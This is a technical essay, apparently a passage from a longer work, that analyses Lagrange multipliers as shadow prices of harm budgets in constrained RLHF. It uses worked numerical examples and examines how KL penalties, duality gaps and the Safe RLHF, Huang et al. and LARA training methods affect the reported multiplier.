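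For example, suppose half of users send the locked-door prompt and half send the medicine prompt, where an answer has r = 8 and c = 4. Only the first prompt can lead to a break-in and only the second to a medical injury, and the developer averages each harm over all users. The break-in budget is 1, which allows an average harm score of 2 on the door prompt. The medical budget is 0.5, which allows an average of 1 on the medicine prompt, so the model answers that prompt a quarter of the time. The average helpfulness is 7 on the door prompt and 2 on the medicine prompt, or 4.5 overall. The multipliers are 1 for break-ins and 2 for medical injuries.

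The ratio of the two multipliers is the increase in one budget that makes up for each point cut from the other, when the cut is small. Suppose the developer lowers the medical budget by 0.1. This lowers overall average helpfulness by 0.2 points, and raising the break-in budget by 0.2 restores them. Average helpfulness rises to 7.4 on the door prompt and falls to 1.6 on the medicine prompt, so the overall average is again 4.5. The ratio is 2 because, at the margin, one point of medical harm allows as much helpfulness as two points of break-in harm.

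This ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the helpfulness scores. If the developer doubled every score, both multipliers would double and their ratio would still be 2. The ratio compares how much helpfulness the model could gain from slightly more of each kind of harm under the present budgets, so different budgets could change which multiplier is larger. If the break-in budget were 0.25, the multipliers would be 6 for break-ins and 2 for medical injuries, even though the harms themselves would be the same.

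A developer can also use a ratio other than 1 to decide where to move budget. If a point of harm is equally bad on both scales, moving 0.1 from the break-in budget to the medical budget loses 0.1 of helpfulness and gains 0.2. With a single shared budget, this shift would happen automatically.

Bertsekas also worked out the best way to relax several limits at once. If developers measure total relaxation as the square root of the sum of the squared increases, they gain the most per unit by relaxing each limit in proportion to its multiplier. In the example, they should raise the medical budget by twice as much as the break-in budget, for a gain of about 2.24 points per unit. If they instead measure the total as the plain sum of the two increases, all of it should go to the medical budget, for a gain of 2 points per unit.

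A multiplier can also be positive when relaxing its own budget gains nothing. An example from Bertsekas, adapted here to harm budgets, shows how. Gaining y points of helpfulness requires y points of one harm and at least y² points of another, and both budgets are zero. The smallest optimal multipliers are 1 for the first harm and 0 for the second. But raising only the first budget gains nothing, because the second still rules out any positive y. If the first budget rises to 0.1 and the second to 0.01, helpfulness rises by 0.1. The second budget needs only a tiny increase, so its multiplier can be zero even though it prevents any gain when it stays at zero. The bounding inequality still holds, since a gain of zero is less than the bound, but each multiplier can no longer be read as the gain from relaxing one budget alone.

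A problem can have a separate budget for every training example. In *A Lagrangian Duality Approach to Active Learning*, Elenter, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro (2022) limited a model's error on each labelled example in order to choose which unlabelled examples people should label next. They proved that, under strong duality, the negatives of the multipliers are subgradients of the lowest achievable average error. Tightening the limit on one example therefore raises that error at a rate of at least its multiplier. They took a high multiplier as a sign that an example is informative, trained a small network to predict the multipliers of unlabelled examples, and picked a varied set with high predicted multipliers.

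### Prices for steps and tokens

*CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) applies the result to computing resources. Its system answers questions using a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between people, films and other entities. One agent adds and deletes links in a working copy of the graph, another follows paths through it, and a third selects the text that a language model will read. The system maximises accuracy subject to separate limits on the average number of edits, interaction steps and selected tokens.

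They state in Proposition 1 that, "under standard regularity", the derivative of the best achievable accuracy with respect to each budget equals that budget's optimal multiplier. In a one-sentence proof, they call this a standard consequence of the envelope theorem for convex constrained Markov decision processes and of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the usual conditions for an optimum under constraints. They refer to the next appendix for the KKT conditions.

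That appendix uses six assumptions to show that training converges, but none of them ensures that the best achievable accuracy has a derivative with respect to the budgets. Rewards and costs must be bounded, and the penalised objective must be smooth in the model's parameters. The errors in the gradient estimates must fade, and their variance must stay bounded. The multipliers must change more slowly than the policy, and the update rule may add only a small bias.

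The proposition that each optimal multiplier is a marginal gain needs strong duality and a unique set of optimal multipliers. Convexity and Slater's condition would guarantee strong duality. Slater's condition is easy to meet here, since agents that stop at once use no edits, steps or tokens and so stay below every positive budget. Uniqueness is harder to guarantee. If the agents can randomise over a finite number of plans, the best achievable accuracy is piecewise linear in the budgets, as in the locked-door example, and the derivative in the proposition does not exist at a kink. The kinks are usually small when there are many varied questions, because as a budget grows, the increase is used on one question after another, and the gains on successive questions are similar. Morand, Reffett and Tarafdar give a fuller statement in *A nonsmooth approach to envelope theorems*. They rely on the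 strict Mangasarian–Fromovitz constraint qualification, which makes the multipliers unique, and give separate conditions for one-sided and ordinary derivatives.

Zhao and colleagues read the multiplier on steps as the gain in accuracy from one more interaction step on average, and the multiplier on tokens as the gain from one more token. The token reading is safer because one more token is a very small change to their default budget of 512. One more step is a large change, since the system follows paths of at most four links by default, so the multiplier gives only an upper limit on the gain.

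## What the multiplier measures when there is a KL penalty

Without a KL penalty, the value function V(τ) measures helpfulness alone, and its slope λ* is the gain in helpfulness per unit increase in the budget τ. With a penalty, V(τ) is helpfulness minus the penalty. λ* is still the slope of V, but it now combines the change in helpfulness with the change in the policy's distance from the reference model as the budget rises. Chittepu and colleagues call λ* "a shadow price for harmfulness", which is correct as long as the price is in units of helpfulness minus the penalty. That quantity can differ a great deal from helpfulness. Separating the two changes requires knowing the best policy, for which the penalty gives an exact formula.

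### The best policy for a given multiplier

Fix λ and consider a single prompt x. The best policy maximises the average of r − λc, minus β times the KL divergence. Huang and colleagues and Chittepu and colleagues both give the solution:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities by an exponential factor that grows with the combined score. It then divides by Z(x), the reference model's average of that factor, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If one response scores β points higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e (about 2.7) times what it was under the reference model. With β = 0.1, a lead of 0.1 points has this effect.

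To prove the formula, take logarithms and solve for the combined score:

r − λc = β · ln(π_λ/π_ref) + β · ln Z

Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy π:

E_π[r − λc] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_λ)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. The right-hand side is therefore largest when π = π_λ, where it equals β · ln Z. Averaging over prompts and adding λτ gives the dual function in closed form:

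g(λ) = β · E_x[ln Z(x)] + λτ

Huang and colleagues derive the same expression from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which writes the logarithm of an average exponential as a maximum over distributions. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) also derives this form and notes that the constrained problem has a single best policy because the KL divergence is strictly convex.

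### Searching for one number

The closed form leaves only λ to find. As λ rises, each response's log-probability changes at the rate −(c − c̄)/β, where c̄ is the policy's average harm score on that prompt, so probability moves from responses with above-average harm to those with below-average harm. The average of any score f therefore changes at the rate −Cov(f, c)/β. The covariance Cov(f, c) is positive when f tends to be higher on responses with higher harm scores. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same identity to measure how fast probability moves into a set of hard cases as this kind of reweighting gets stronger.

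Differentiating g, and using the identity with f = c for the second derivative, gives:

g′(λ) = τ − E[c]

g″(λ) = E_x[Var(c)]/β

The averages are over the responses of π_λ, and Var(c) is the variance of the harm score on one prompt. A variance can't be negative, so g′ never falls as λ rises. If the average harm score at λ = 0 is within the budget, λ* is zero. Otherwise g is lowest where g′ is zero, which is where the average harm score equals the budget.

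Suppose a model can either refuse a prompt, with r = 0 and c = 0, or comply, with r = 2 and c = 1. The reference model does each half the time, β is 1 and the budget is 0.2. At λ = 2 the combined scores are equal, so the policy complies half the time and exceeds the budget. At λ = 4 it complies 12 per cent of the time, which leaves some of the budget unused. It complies 27 per cent of the time at λ = 3 and 18 per cent at λ = 3.5. Repeatedly halving the interval between these values gives λ* = 3.39.

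A developer can test every value of λ on the same set of responses from the reference model. For each prompt, they weight each response by exp((r − λc)/β) and take the weighted average of the harm scores. Huang and colleagues note that this estimate is slightly biased but stabilises quickly as the number of responses per prompt grows.

The search for λ has a single answer unless every response to a given prompt has the same harm score, in which case no policy could change the average harm. V therefore has no kinks. In the locked-door example without a KL penalty, every λ from 1 to 6 was optimal at a budget of 1. With a penalty of β = 1 and a reference model that gives each of the three responses a probability of one third, the only optimal λ at that budget is 2.52. As the budget rises from about 0.73 to about 1.12, λ falls smoothly from 5 to 2.

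The formulas also show how quickly the price changes. At the optimum, the average harm score equals τ, so λ* falls at the rate β/E_x[Var(c)] as the budget rises. In the two-response example, the variance at τ = 0.2 is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the price is falling at a rate of 6.25 per unit of budget. Raising the budget from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the price from 3.39 to 2.85.

### The gain in helpfulness itself

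In the two-response example, the average harm score is the probability of complying. When the policy uses the whole budget, this probability is τ and the average helpfulness is 2τ. Each extra unit of harm therefore adds exactly 2 points of helpfulness, whatever the budget. The price is different. Setting the odds of complying, τ/(1 − τ), equal to exp(2 − λ) gives:

λ* = 2 − ln(τ/(1 − τ))

| Budget (τ) | Helpfulness | KL charge | λ* | Marginal gain in helpfulness | Marginal change in KL charge |
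|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 4.20 | 2 | −2.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 3.39 | 2 | −1.39 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.40 | 0.08 | 1.15 | 2 | 0.85 |
| 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Raising the budget from 0.20 to 0.21 adds 0.02 points of helpfulness. It also moves the policy closer to the reference model, which complies half the time, so the KL penalty falls by about 0.014. The objective rises by about 0.034, consistent with the multiplier of 3.39. Raising the budget from 0.70 to 0.71 also adds 0.02 points of helpfulness, but it moves the policy away from the reference model. The KL penalty rises by about 0.009, so the objective rises by only 0.011.

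The same accounting works for any problem with a KL penalty. V(τ) is E[r] − β · KL and its slope is λ*, so while the policy uses the whole budget:

dE[r]/dτ = λ* + β · dKL/dτ

The price is higher than the marginal gain in helpfulness when a larger budget moves the policy closer to the reference model, and lower when it moves the policy further away.

The covariance identity gives the marginal gain in helpfulness without any need to measure how the KL divergence changes. As λ rises, average helpfulness changes at the rate −E_x[Cov(r, c)]/β and average harm at the rate −E_x[Var(c)]/β. Dividing one by the other cancels β:

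dE[r]/dτ = E_x[Cov(r, c)] / E_x[Var(c)]

This formula gives the slope of a least-squares line fitted to helpfulness and harm scores after subtracting each prompt's averages. In the two-response example, the covariance is 2τ(1 − τ) and the variance is τ(1 − τ), so the slope is 2 at every budget. The formula no longer contains β, but β can still affect the result through the policy that produces the responses.

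The covariance and variance must be computed within each prompt, because training changes the policy's responses but not which prompts users send. Suppose half of users send the two-response prompt, on which the policy complies half the time. The other half send a prompt on which every response has r = 0 and c = 3. The slope within prompts is still 2, but pooling all the responses gives a slope of −0.22, as though more harm came with less helpfulness. The pooled slope mostly reflects the difference between the two prompts.

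With a KL penalty, the multiplier λ* can be zero even when more harm would still bring more helpfulness, as the last row of the table shows. With no limit on harm, the policy would comply about 88 per cent of the time, so a budget that allows more than this goes partly unused and λ* is zero. Complying more often would still add 2 points of helpfulness per point of harm, but the policy stops at 88 per cent because the KL penalty is by then rising just as fast. In the locked-door example, which had no KL penalty, a multiplier of zero did mean that extra harm would bring no more helpfulness, because the policy already gave the most helpful answer every time.

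Very strict budgets have the opposite problem, because the multiplier can be very high even when the model would give up little helpfulness by causing no harm at all. The multiplier is 6.6 at a budget of 0.01 and 8.9 at 0.001, and it grows without limit as the budget approaches zero, because the slope of the KL divergence becomes infinite as a probability goes to zero. But the total loss from ruling out compliance is limited. Going from a budget of 0.2 to 0 lowers helpfulness by 0.4 points and raises the KL penalty by 0.5.

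The multiplier and the marginal gain in helpfulness can even have opposite signs. Suppose the reference model answers a rude message with an insult 90 per cent of the time and politely the rest of the time. The insult has r = 0 and c = 1, and the polite answer has r = 1 and c = 0. With β = 1 and a budget of 0.2, λ* is 2.58. A slightly larger budget would allow more insults, and helpfulness would fall by 1 point per extra unit of harm. The objective would still rise by about 2.58 per unit, because the policy would move closer to the reference model and the KL penalty would fall by about 3.58 per unit.

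### How the penalty moves the price

For a general β, the price in the two-response example is:

λ* = 2 − β · ln(τ/(1 − τ))

At a budget of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.14 with β = 0.1, the value in Dai and colleagues' experiments, and 3.39 with β = 1. The policy is the same in both cases and complies with one request in five, with an average helpfulness score of 0.4 and an average harm score of 0.2. Users would see no difference between the two models, even though the price of harm is about 58% higher with β = 1.

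A larger β can raise or lower the multiplier. At a budget of 0.7, where the policy complies more often than the reference model, the multiplier is 1.92 with β = 0.1 and 1.15 with β = 1. It reaches zero at about β = 2.36, because the penalty alone then keeps compliance down to 70 per cent.

The multiplier also depends on the reference model. With a budget of 0.2 and β = 1, it would be 5.58 if the reference model complied 90 per cent of the time instead of half the time. It would be 2 if the reference model complied 20 per cent of the time, because the best policy would be the reference model itself and a small change would leave the KL penalty almost unchanged. Two developers with the same reward model, cost model and budget could therefore report multipliers of 2 and 5.58 just because they started from different models.

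The price also depends on the measure of distance. Huang and colleagues show that their two-stage method extends to other divergences, including the χ²-divergence, which is the sum of the squared changes in probability, each divided by the original probability. At τ = 0.2 and β = 1, using it instead of the KL divergence would raise the price from 3.39 to 4.4, again without changing the policy. The price would also stay finite as the budget approached zero, reaching 6.

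The KL penalty also qualifies the earlier result about several budgets, because the ratio between two multipliers can depend on the scale of the helpfulness scores. If a developer doubles every helpfulness score, the multipliers double only if β doubles as well. In the two-response example at τ = 0.2, doubling the scores but not β raises λ* from 3.39 to 5.39.

### Whether the KL charge stands for real goods

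One reply is that the shadow price should include the KL penalty because the penalty represents things that developers and users want. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the reference model encodes fluency, instruction-following and information about which responses are reasonable. The penalty also limits drift towards odd text whose high scores are unreliable, a problem that *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls "reward overoptimization". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a KL penalty the most popular safeguard against this, used in most implementations as of 2026.

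If the reply is right, λ* has a clear meaning. From the formula for π_λ, any small change to the best policy satisfies:

change in E[r] = λ* · change in E[c] + β · change in KL

If a change doesn't affect the KL divergence from the reference model, the last term is zero and λ* is the helpfulness gained per unit of extra harm. If that divergence measures lost fluency and reliability, λ* is the trade-off between helpfulness and harm at constant quality. In the locked-door example with β = 1 and a budget of 1, an extra 0.01 of harm at constant divergence adds about 0.025 points of helpfulness. When the developer raises the budget by 0.01 and lets the divergence adjust, helpfulness rises by only 0.0225, and the rest of the gain in the objective comes from a smaller KL penalty. The two-response example doesn't allow this comparison because its policy can't change its average harm without also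 changing its divergence.

A price of zero also makes sense on this view. At 88 per cent compliance, another point of harm would add 2 points of helpfulness but lose 2 points' worth of quality, for no net gain.

The reply requires the KL penalty to measure these goods at the right rate, but a penalty can keep a policy from going wrong without doing so. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested the penalty by training a policy on a proxy reward model and scoring it with a "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement. When they varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping the training early would. It also widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They cautioned that the result might be particularly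 sensitive to their training settings. If the result holds more widely, a developer could get similar protection by stopping early, with no KL term in the objective and therefore none in the shadow price.

The KL penalty also doesn't distinguish a loss of quality from a change that the developer wants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual calculation, in which the penalty at each token is β times the difference between its log-probabilities under the new policy and the reference model, regardless of the token's content. In the two-response example, a policy that complies 20 per cent of the time differs from the reference model only in refusing more often. Its refusals are as fluent as before, and the reward model's training data covers them just as well. The 1.39 points that the KL penalty adds to the multiplier at this budget therefore don't reflect any gain in fluency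 or reliability. They reflect a reward for complying as often as the reference model did, which is the behaviour the budget is meant to reduce.

A defender of the KL penalty can answer that the reference model's behavior is evidence about which responses are good. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) draws on work by Korbak and colleagues to describe training with a KL penalty as an approximate Bayesian update, in which the reference model supplies the prior probabilities, the reward supplies the evidence and β controls how strongly the evidence counts. In the two-response example, the prior odds of complying are 1 to 1, and a budget of 0.2 requires odds of 1 to 4. Complying must therefore have a combined score 1.39β points below that of refusing. Complying adds 2 points of helpfulness, so λ*, the penalty on its one point of harm, must be 2 + 1.39β. This explains why λ* depends on β, but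 it also makes λ* the penalty needed to bring a particular model to a particular budget. A safer reference model would need a smaller penalty, even though the harm would be just as bad.

How much of the KL charge belongs in the price therefore depends on what moved the policy away from the reference model. If a high helpfulness score comes partly from errors in the reward model, subtracting the KL charge from the score may bring it closer to true helpfulness, and λ* may be the better guide. If the policy has mainly learned to refuse, as in the two-response example, the covariance ratio is the better guide to what users gain. A developer can calculate both from the weighted responses used to find λ*, since each response has a helpfulness score and a harm score. At a budget of 0.2 with β = 1, the developer would report a price of 3.39, consisting of 2 points of helpfulness and 1.39 points of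 reduced KL charge, and would name the reference model.

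## Whether trained models yield the price the theory describes

The first premise of the argument from multiplier to worth is that the reported number is λ*, the optimal multiplier of the stated problem. The examples so far met this premise by construction, because their policies could give any response any probability and λ* was computed exactly. A real model is a neural network that an algorithm adjusts in small steps, often while also adjusting λ. The final λ equals λ* only if the network can come close to the best policy, training has converged, and the algorithm optimized the stated objective.

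### Policies that act in many steps

When a policy chooses a whole response at once, flipping a coin between two policies averages their scores, which makes V concave and closes the duality gap. A language model builds its response token by token, and averaging two models' probabilities at each step does not average their scores. Suppose each response has two sentences, and the harm score is 4 if both are explicit and 0 otherwise. Model A never writes an explicit sentence and model B always does. Flipping a coin between the models gives an average harm score of 2. A model that independently makes each sentence explicit with probability one half writes two explicit sentences a quarter of the time, so its average is 1.

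Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that many-step problems have no gap either. They described each policy by its occupation measure, which is how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. The average scores are linear in this measure, and the measures that policies can produce form a convex set, so the measure halfway between A's and B's belongs to some policy. In the example, that policy makes the first sentence explicit half the time and then matches the second sentence to the first. It doesn't need to store the result of a coin flip, because the text so far already shows it. V is therefore concave, and strong duality follows if the scores are bounded and Slater's condition holds.

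This result covers all policies, while a network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues call a network ε-universal if it can approximate every policy closely enough that, in any state, the differences in action probabilities add up to at most ε. Let D be the lowest dual bound for the network and V the best value over all policies. Their second theorem is:

V ≥ D ≥ V − (B_r + λ_ε · B_c) · ε/(1 − γ)

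Here B_r and B_c are the largest absolute values of the two scores, γ is the discount applied at each step, and λ_ε is the optimal multiplier for a slightly stricter budget. The factor 1/(1 − γ) allows for errors that build up over many steps.

This bound can be very loose for a language model. If both scores lie between −10 and 10, λ_ε is 2, ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the error may be as large as 30 points. Each response receives only one helpfulness score in that range, so a bound of 30 excludes nothing. Treating the whole response as one step stops error from accumulating across tokens and lowers the bound to 0.3 points. But ε must then measure differences over complete responses, and small differences at each of several hundred tokens can add up to a large one.

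A bound on values also leaves some room for error in the multiplier, which is a slope. If D is within K of V at every nearby budget, the network's multiplier lies between these two limits for any h:

(V(τ + h) − V(τ) − K)/h ≤ λ ≤ (V(τ) − V(τ − h) + K)/h

In the locked-door example at τ = 2, with K = 0.3 and h = 1, the multiplier could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3.

Paternain and colleagues tested the theory on a small grid where an agent had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99 per cent probability. When they solved for the best policy exactly at each value of the multiplier, the duality gap effectively vanished. When they took a single gradient step instead, it shrank more slowly. They also made the agent treat groups of neighbouring squares alike, and the gap grew as the groups got larger. With the largest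 groups, the agent could not learn a successful policy.

### The price when there is a gap

The locked-door example has a duality gap when the model must commit to a single response. V is then a step function, equal to 0 for budgets below 1, 6 from 1 up to 4, and 9 from 4 onwards. At τ = 2 the best policy scores 6 and the dual bound is 7, with λ* = 1. Yet V is flat there, so a slightly larger budget does not raise the score.

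In this case λ* is the slope of the dual bound, because for each λ the dual function is a straight line in τ with slope λ. D(τ) is the lowest of these lines at each budget, and it is the smallest concave function that never falls below V. In the example, D is the value function of a model that may mix its responses. So λ* = 1 is the correct price for a model that can mix, but not for the committed model. Raising the committed model's budget from 2 to 3 gains nothing, while raising it from 2 to 4 gains 3 points, or 1.5 per unit.

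This gap becomes very small when there are many different prompts. Suppose users send 1,000 prompts, each with the same three possible responses and scores, and the model must choose one response for each. It can give the full answer to 333 and the cautious answer to 667. The average harm score is then 1.999 and the average helpfulness is 6.999, so the gap is 0.001 instead of 1. V is still a staircase, but its steps are so small that its overall slope is 1. The network must tell the prompts apart, because if it treated all 1,000 alike, as the agent on the coarse grid treated neighbouring squares, the gap would be 1 again.

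The way people run the model after training matters more. Dai and colleagues sampled responses during training at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, but evaluated the finished models with greedy search, which always takes the most probable next token. Suppose the two-response model from the previous section complies 20 per cent of the time when sampled. Under greedy search it always refuses, so its harm score falls from 0.2 to 0. If it complies 70 per cent of the time when sampled, it always complies under greedy search, and its harm score rises from 0.7 to 1. The multiplier from training is the shadow price for the sampled policy, so a developer who deploys a different policy needs to recalculate it.

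### How Safe RLHF adjusts its multiplier

The usual way to search for λ* during training, which Paternain and colleagues analyse, moves λ in proportion to the excess harm and stops it at zero:

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (average harm − τ))

The step size is η. Dai and colleagues use a different rule:

ln(new λ) = ln λ + α · λ · (measured harm − τ)

The measured harm is a moving average of recent harm scores, and α is a learning rate. The rule updates the logarithm of λ, so λ stays above zero. In theory, the multiplier should be exactly zero when the average harm is below the budget, but this rule can only approach zero. Suppose λ starts at 1, α and η are 0.01, and the average harm stays 3 points below the budget. The usual rule reaches zero after 34 updates. Safe RLHF's λ is still about 0.5 after 34 updates and about 0.03 after 1,000. A small positive λ at the end of training is therefore not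 evidence that the harm budget is limiting the model.

The rule also makes λ depend on its starting value until training settles. For small steps, each update lowers 1/λ by about α times the excess harm. Suppose two runs have the same excess harm, enough to lower 1/λ by 0.5 in total. The run that starts at λ = 1 ends at 2, and the run that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.67. λ stops moving only after the average harm has stayed at the budget for some time, and it can't lose the influence of its starting value before then.

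Dai and colleagues used these settings in their three rounds of training, with β = 0.1 throughout:

| Round | Harm budget (τ) | Initial λ | Learning rate of λ (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 |

They show the curve of λ over the first round, next to the moving average of the harm score. A reader can read the price from such a curve where λ is level and the average harm equals the budget.

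Huang and colleagues note that methods which alternate between updating the policy and updating λ do not necessarily converge, and that replacing full policy optimisation with a single gradient step, as Safe RLHF does, can lead to poor convergence. In the locked-door example without a KL penalty, the best policy's average harm drops abruptly from 4 to 1 as λ passes 1. With a budget of 2 and a step size of 0.1, the usual rule raises λ by 0.2 when harm is 4 and lowers it by 0.1 when harm is 1. λ therefore stays close to the correct price, but the policy keeps switching between two answers, neither of which is optimal for the budget.

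Paternain and colleagues' convergence theorem covers this kind of training if, for each λ, the learning algorithm gets within some fixed distance of the best value of the Lagrangian. The final error includes that distance, which is unknown for a large language model because nobody can calculate the best value directly. The theorem also concerns the value of the dual function. If that function is nearly flat around its minimum, a run can come very close to the lowest value while λ is still far from λ*.

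### A KL penalty that grows with the multiplier

Even a settled λ from Safe RLHF solves a slightly different problem from the one stated at the start. Write k for ln(π/π_ref), whose average is the KL divergence. The stated problem subtracts βk from the helpfulness score. Dai and colleagues instead subtract half of it from the helpfulness score and add the other half to the harm score:

adjusted helpfulness = r − (β/2) · k

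adjusted harm = c + (β/2) · k

Training then maximises the first minus λ times the second, which is:

r − λc − (β/2) · (1 + λ) · k

The KL penalty therefore has weight (β/2)(1 + λ) instead of β. They split the penalty this way because they divide the whole expression by 1 + λ, which stops the updates from growing with λ. With β = 0.1, the weight is 0.1 when λ = 1, 0.2 when λ = 3 and 0.5 when λ = 9.

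If λ settles and the average harm equals the budget, λ is still a shadow price, but for a problem with this new KL weight. The two-response example shows how much the two prices can differ. At a budget of 0.2, the policy complies 20 per cent of the time under either version.

| β | λ* with a KL weight of β | Settled λ with Safe RLHF's weight | Safe RLHF's KL weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.14 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
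| 1 | 3.39 | 8.78 | 4.89 |

At β = 0.1, the value Dai and colleagues used, the difference in this example is about 4 per cent. At β = 1, the shadow price for the same policy and budget is more than twice as high.

Because the KL weight depends on λ, λ also fails to predict the gain from a small increase in the budget, as a shadow price should. Suppose a developer with β = 1 raises the budget from 0.2 to 0.21 and trains again. The settled λ falls from 8.78 to 7.89, which lowers the KL weight from 4.89 to 4.44. The two runs maximise different objectives, so the change in the objective between them is not the marginal gain that λ measures. The prediction holds only if the developer keeps the KL weight at 4.89 for the second run.

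A high β also limits how much harm a larger λ can remove. As λ grows, the expression divided by 1 + λ approaches −c − (β/2)k, which omits helpfulness but keeps the KL penalty. With β = 1, the policy that maximises this limiting expression complies about 12 per cent of the time. For a budget of 0.1, λ would therefore grow without bound and the model would never meet the limit, although the stated problem has a solution with λ* = 4.20. With β = 0.1, the lowest compliance rate is about two responses in a billion, which is too small to matter in practice.

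Dai and colleagues also add a supervised loss that rewards the model for giving high probability to the answers in Alpaca's instruction data. Its weight is 8 in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. They do not divide this term by 1 + λ, so its weight relative to r − λc also grows with λ. The settled multiplier therefore measures the gain in helpfulness minus the KL penalty and this weighted loss. A developer can avoid both complications by keeping the weights of all other terms fixed relative to the helpfulness score, or can report those weights alongside λ.

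### What Safe RLHF's results test

Dai and colleagues compared their method, Safe RLHF, with training on r − νc for seven fixed values of the weight ν: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They used GPT-4 to judge how often each trained model's responses beat the original model's for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Weights of 0.5 and below, and of 5 and above, improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but Dai and colleagues found that they still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

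They take this as evidence for adjusting λ during training. But the result seems to conflict with the first premise, because in theory a fixed weight does just as well. By Everett's theorem, a model that fully maximises r − νc is optimal for some budget, so no other model can be more helpful without being more harmful. Paternain and colleagues likewise conclude that fixed weights and budgets lead to the same set of best policies. If Safe RLHF beat the fixed weights of 1 and 2 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, either those runs had not reached their optimum or GPT-4's judgements differ from the trained scores. If it beat them on one and lost a little on the other, the best fixed weight may lie between two of the tested values. The first two explanations would count against the premise, but the last would not.

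The paper's best-known result is that the share of responses to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08 per cent for the original model to 2.45 per cent after three rounds. This shows that the whole procedure works, but it is weak evidence about whether λ reached its optimal value. Between rounds, Dai and colleagues collected new preference data and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round, they also had researchers attack the model to find prompts that still produced harmful responses. The reference model changed too, since each round started from the previous round's model. The multipliers from the first and third rounds therefore belong to different problems.

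The model also became more helpful over the three rounds, gaining 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness in human comparisons. A shadow price describes the best attainable policies, where reducing harm means giving up some helpfulness. The original model was well short of those policies, so it could improve on both counts at once, and its gains can't be used to estimate the price.

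### Calculating the multiplier before training

Huang and colleagues estimated λ* before training, so λ stayed fixed during training. To estimate it, they drew 128 responses from Alpaca-7B to each of 1,000 prompts. Their constraint required the average safety score (the harm score with its sign reversed) to exceed the reference model's by a set margin. They chose eight margins: −1.4, 0.1, 1.2, 2.8, 3.5, 4.2, 4.5 and 5.4. The negative margin allowed the trained model to be less safe than the reference model.

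For each margin, they trained a separate model with the estimated λ and measured how much safer its responses to new prompts were. The improvements followed the predicted curve well, and the models nearly met their constraints. This is the most direct evidence for the first premise among these experiments. In theory, the optimal policy for a given λ has a definite average harm, so a trained model with a different average is not optimal for that λ.

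Matching the predicted harm is necessary for an optimal policy but not sufficient. A model can reach the right average harm score while being less helpful than it could be, for instance by refusing the wrong prompts. In the locked-door example, always giving the cautious answer has an average harm score of 1 and a helpfulness of 6. Refusing three quarters of the time and giving the full answer otherwise has the same average harm score, but a helpfulness of 2.25. Huang and colleagues' prediction concerns safety, so testing it would not distinguish these two models. They also measured safety with the cost model they had trained on, which tests the optimisation but not whether the scores are right.

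Estimating λ* accurately requires many responses per prompt. Huang and colleagues found that the estimate became stable with about 600 prompts, but was too high with fewer than about 100 responses to each, especially for strict margins. This is probably because a small sample often contains no safe response. If the reference model refuses a dangerous prompt 1 per cent of the time, 82 per cent of samples of 20 responses contain no refusal, compared with 28 per cent of samples of 128. Reweighting the responses cannot add a missing refusal, so λ has to rise to reduce the average harm on other prompts.

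Chittepu and colleagues prove a guarantee for this kind of estimate, but its constants are too large for it to be useful when the KL penalty β is low. One term contains the factor exp(4(R + ΛC)/β), where R and C are the largest absolute helpfulness and harm scores and Λ is the largest λ in the search. With R = C = 5, Λ = 2 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 10^260. The case for using the estimate in practice therefore depends on experiments such as those by Huang and colleagues.

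### Choosing among finished responses

Chittepu and colleagues call their method of choosing among a model's responses Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA). They estimated λ* from 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each, and obtained 0.6 for Llama-3.2-3B with a harm budget of −4. When they tried smaller values of λ, the responses violated the harm budget. With larger values, the responses met it but were less helpful than they could have been. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern.

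They also varied the budget for the 3-billion-parameter model, choosing the best of 20 responses each time:

| Harm budget (τ) | Estimated λ* | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |

The price behaves as the theory requires. It is zero when the budget is slack and rises as the budget tightens. It becomes very steep near the lowest harm achievable with the model's own responses, and a budget of −5 cannot be met.

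In the third column, however, the average harm at a budget of −4 is −4.131, so the selected responses leave 0.131 of the budget unused even though λ is positive. Complementary slackness rules this out for an optimal multiplier. Interpolating between the rows suggests that a λ of about 0.4, rather than 0.6, would have used the budget exactly. The higher value may be deliberate, since Chittepu and colleagues suggest choosing a high estimate of λ to guard against a change in prompts. The discrepancy could also arise because their formula for λ* applies to the policy that reweights all responses exponentially, while the method picks the best of 20.

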